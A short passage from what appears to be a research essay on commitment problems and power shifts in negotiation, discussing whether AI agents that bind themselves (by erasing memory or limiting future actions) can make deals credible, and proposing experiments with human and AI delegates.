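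If Powell is right that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, the lack of separate work on them matters less. The gap in research on power shifts is more serious. ARIA wants agents to be able to bind themselves, for example by erasing their memory or limiting their future actions. That could make a software agent reliable, but a government could still switch it off and break the deal. The proposals for conditional commitments and renegotiation have the same weakness when one state is about to become too strong to punish.

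Researchers could run fairly cheap experiments in which people and AI delegates negotiate over several rounds while one side grows steadily stronger and either side can break its earlier promises. They could then compare deals with different schedules of concessions to see which ones the stronger side still kept at the end.
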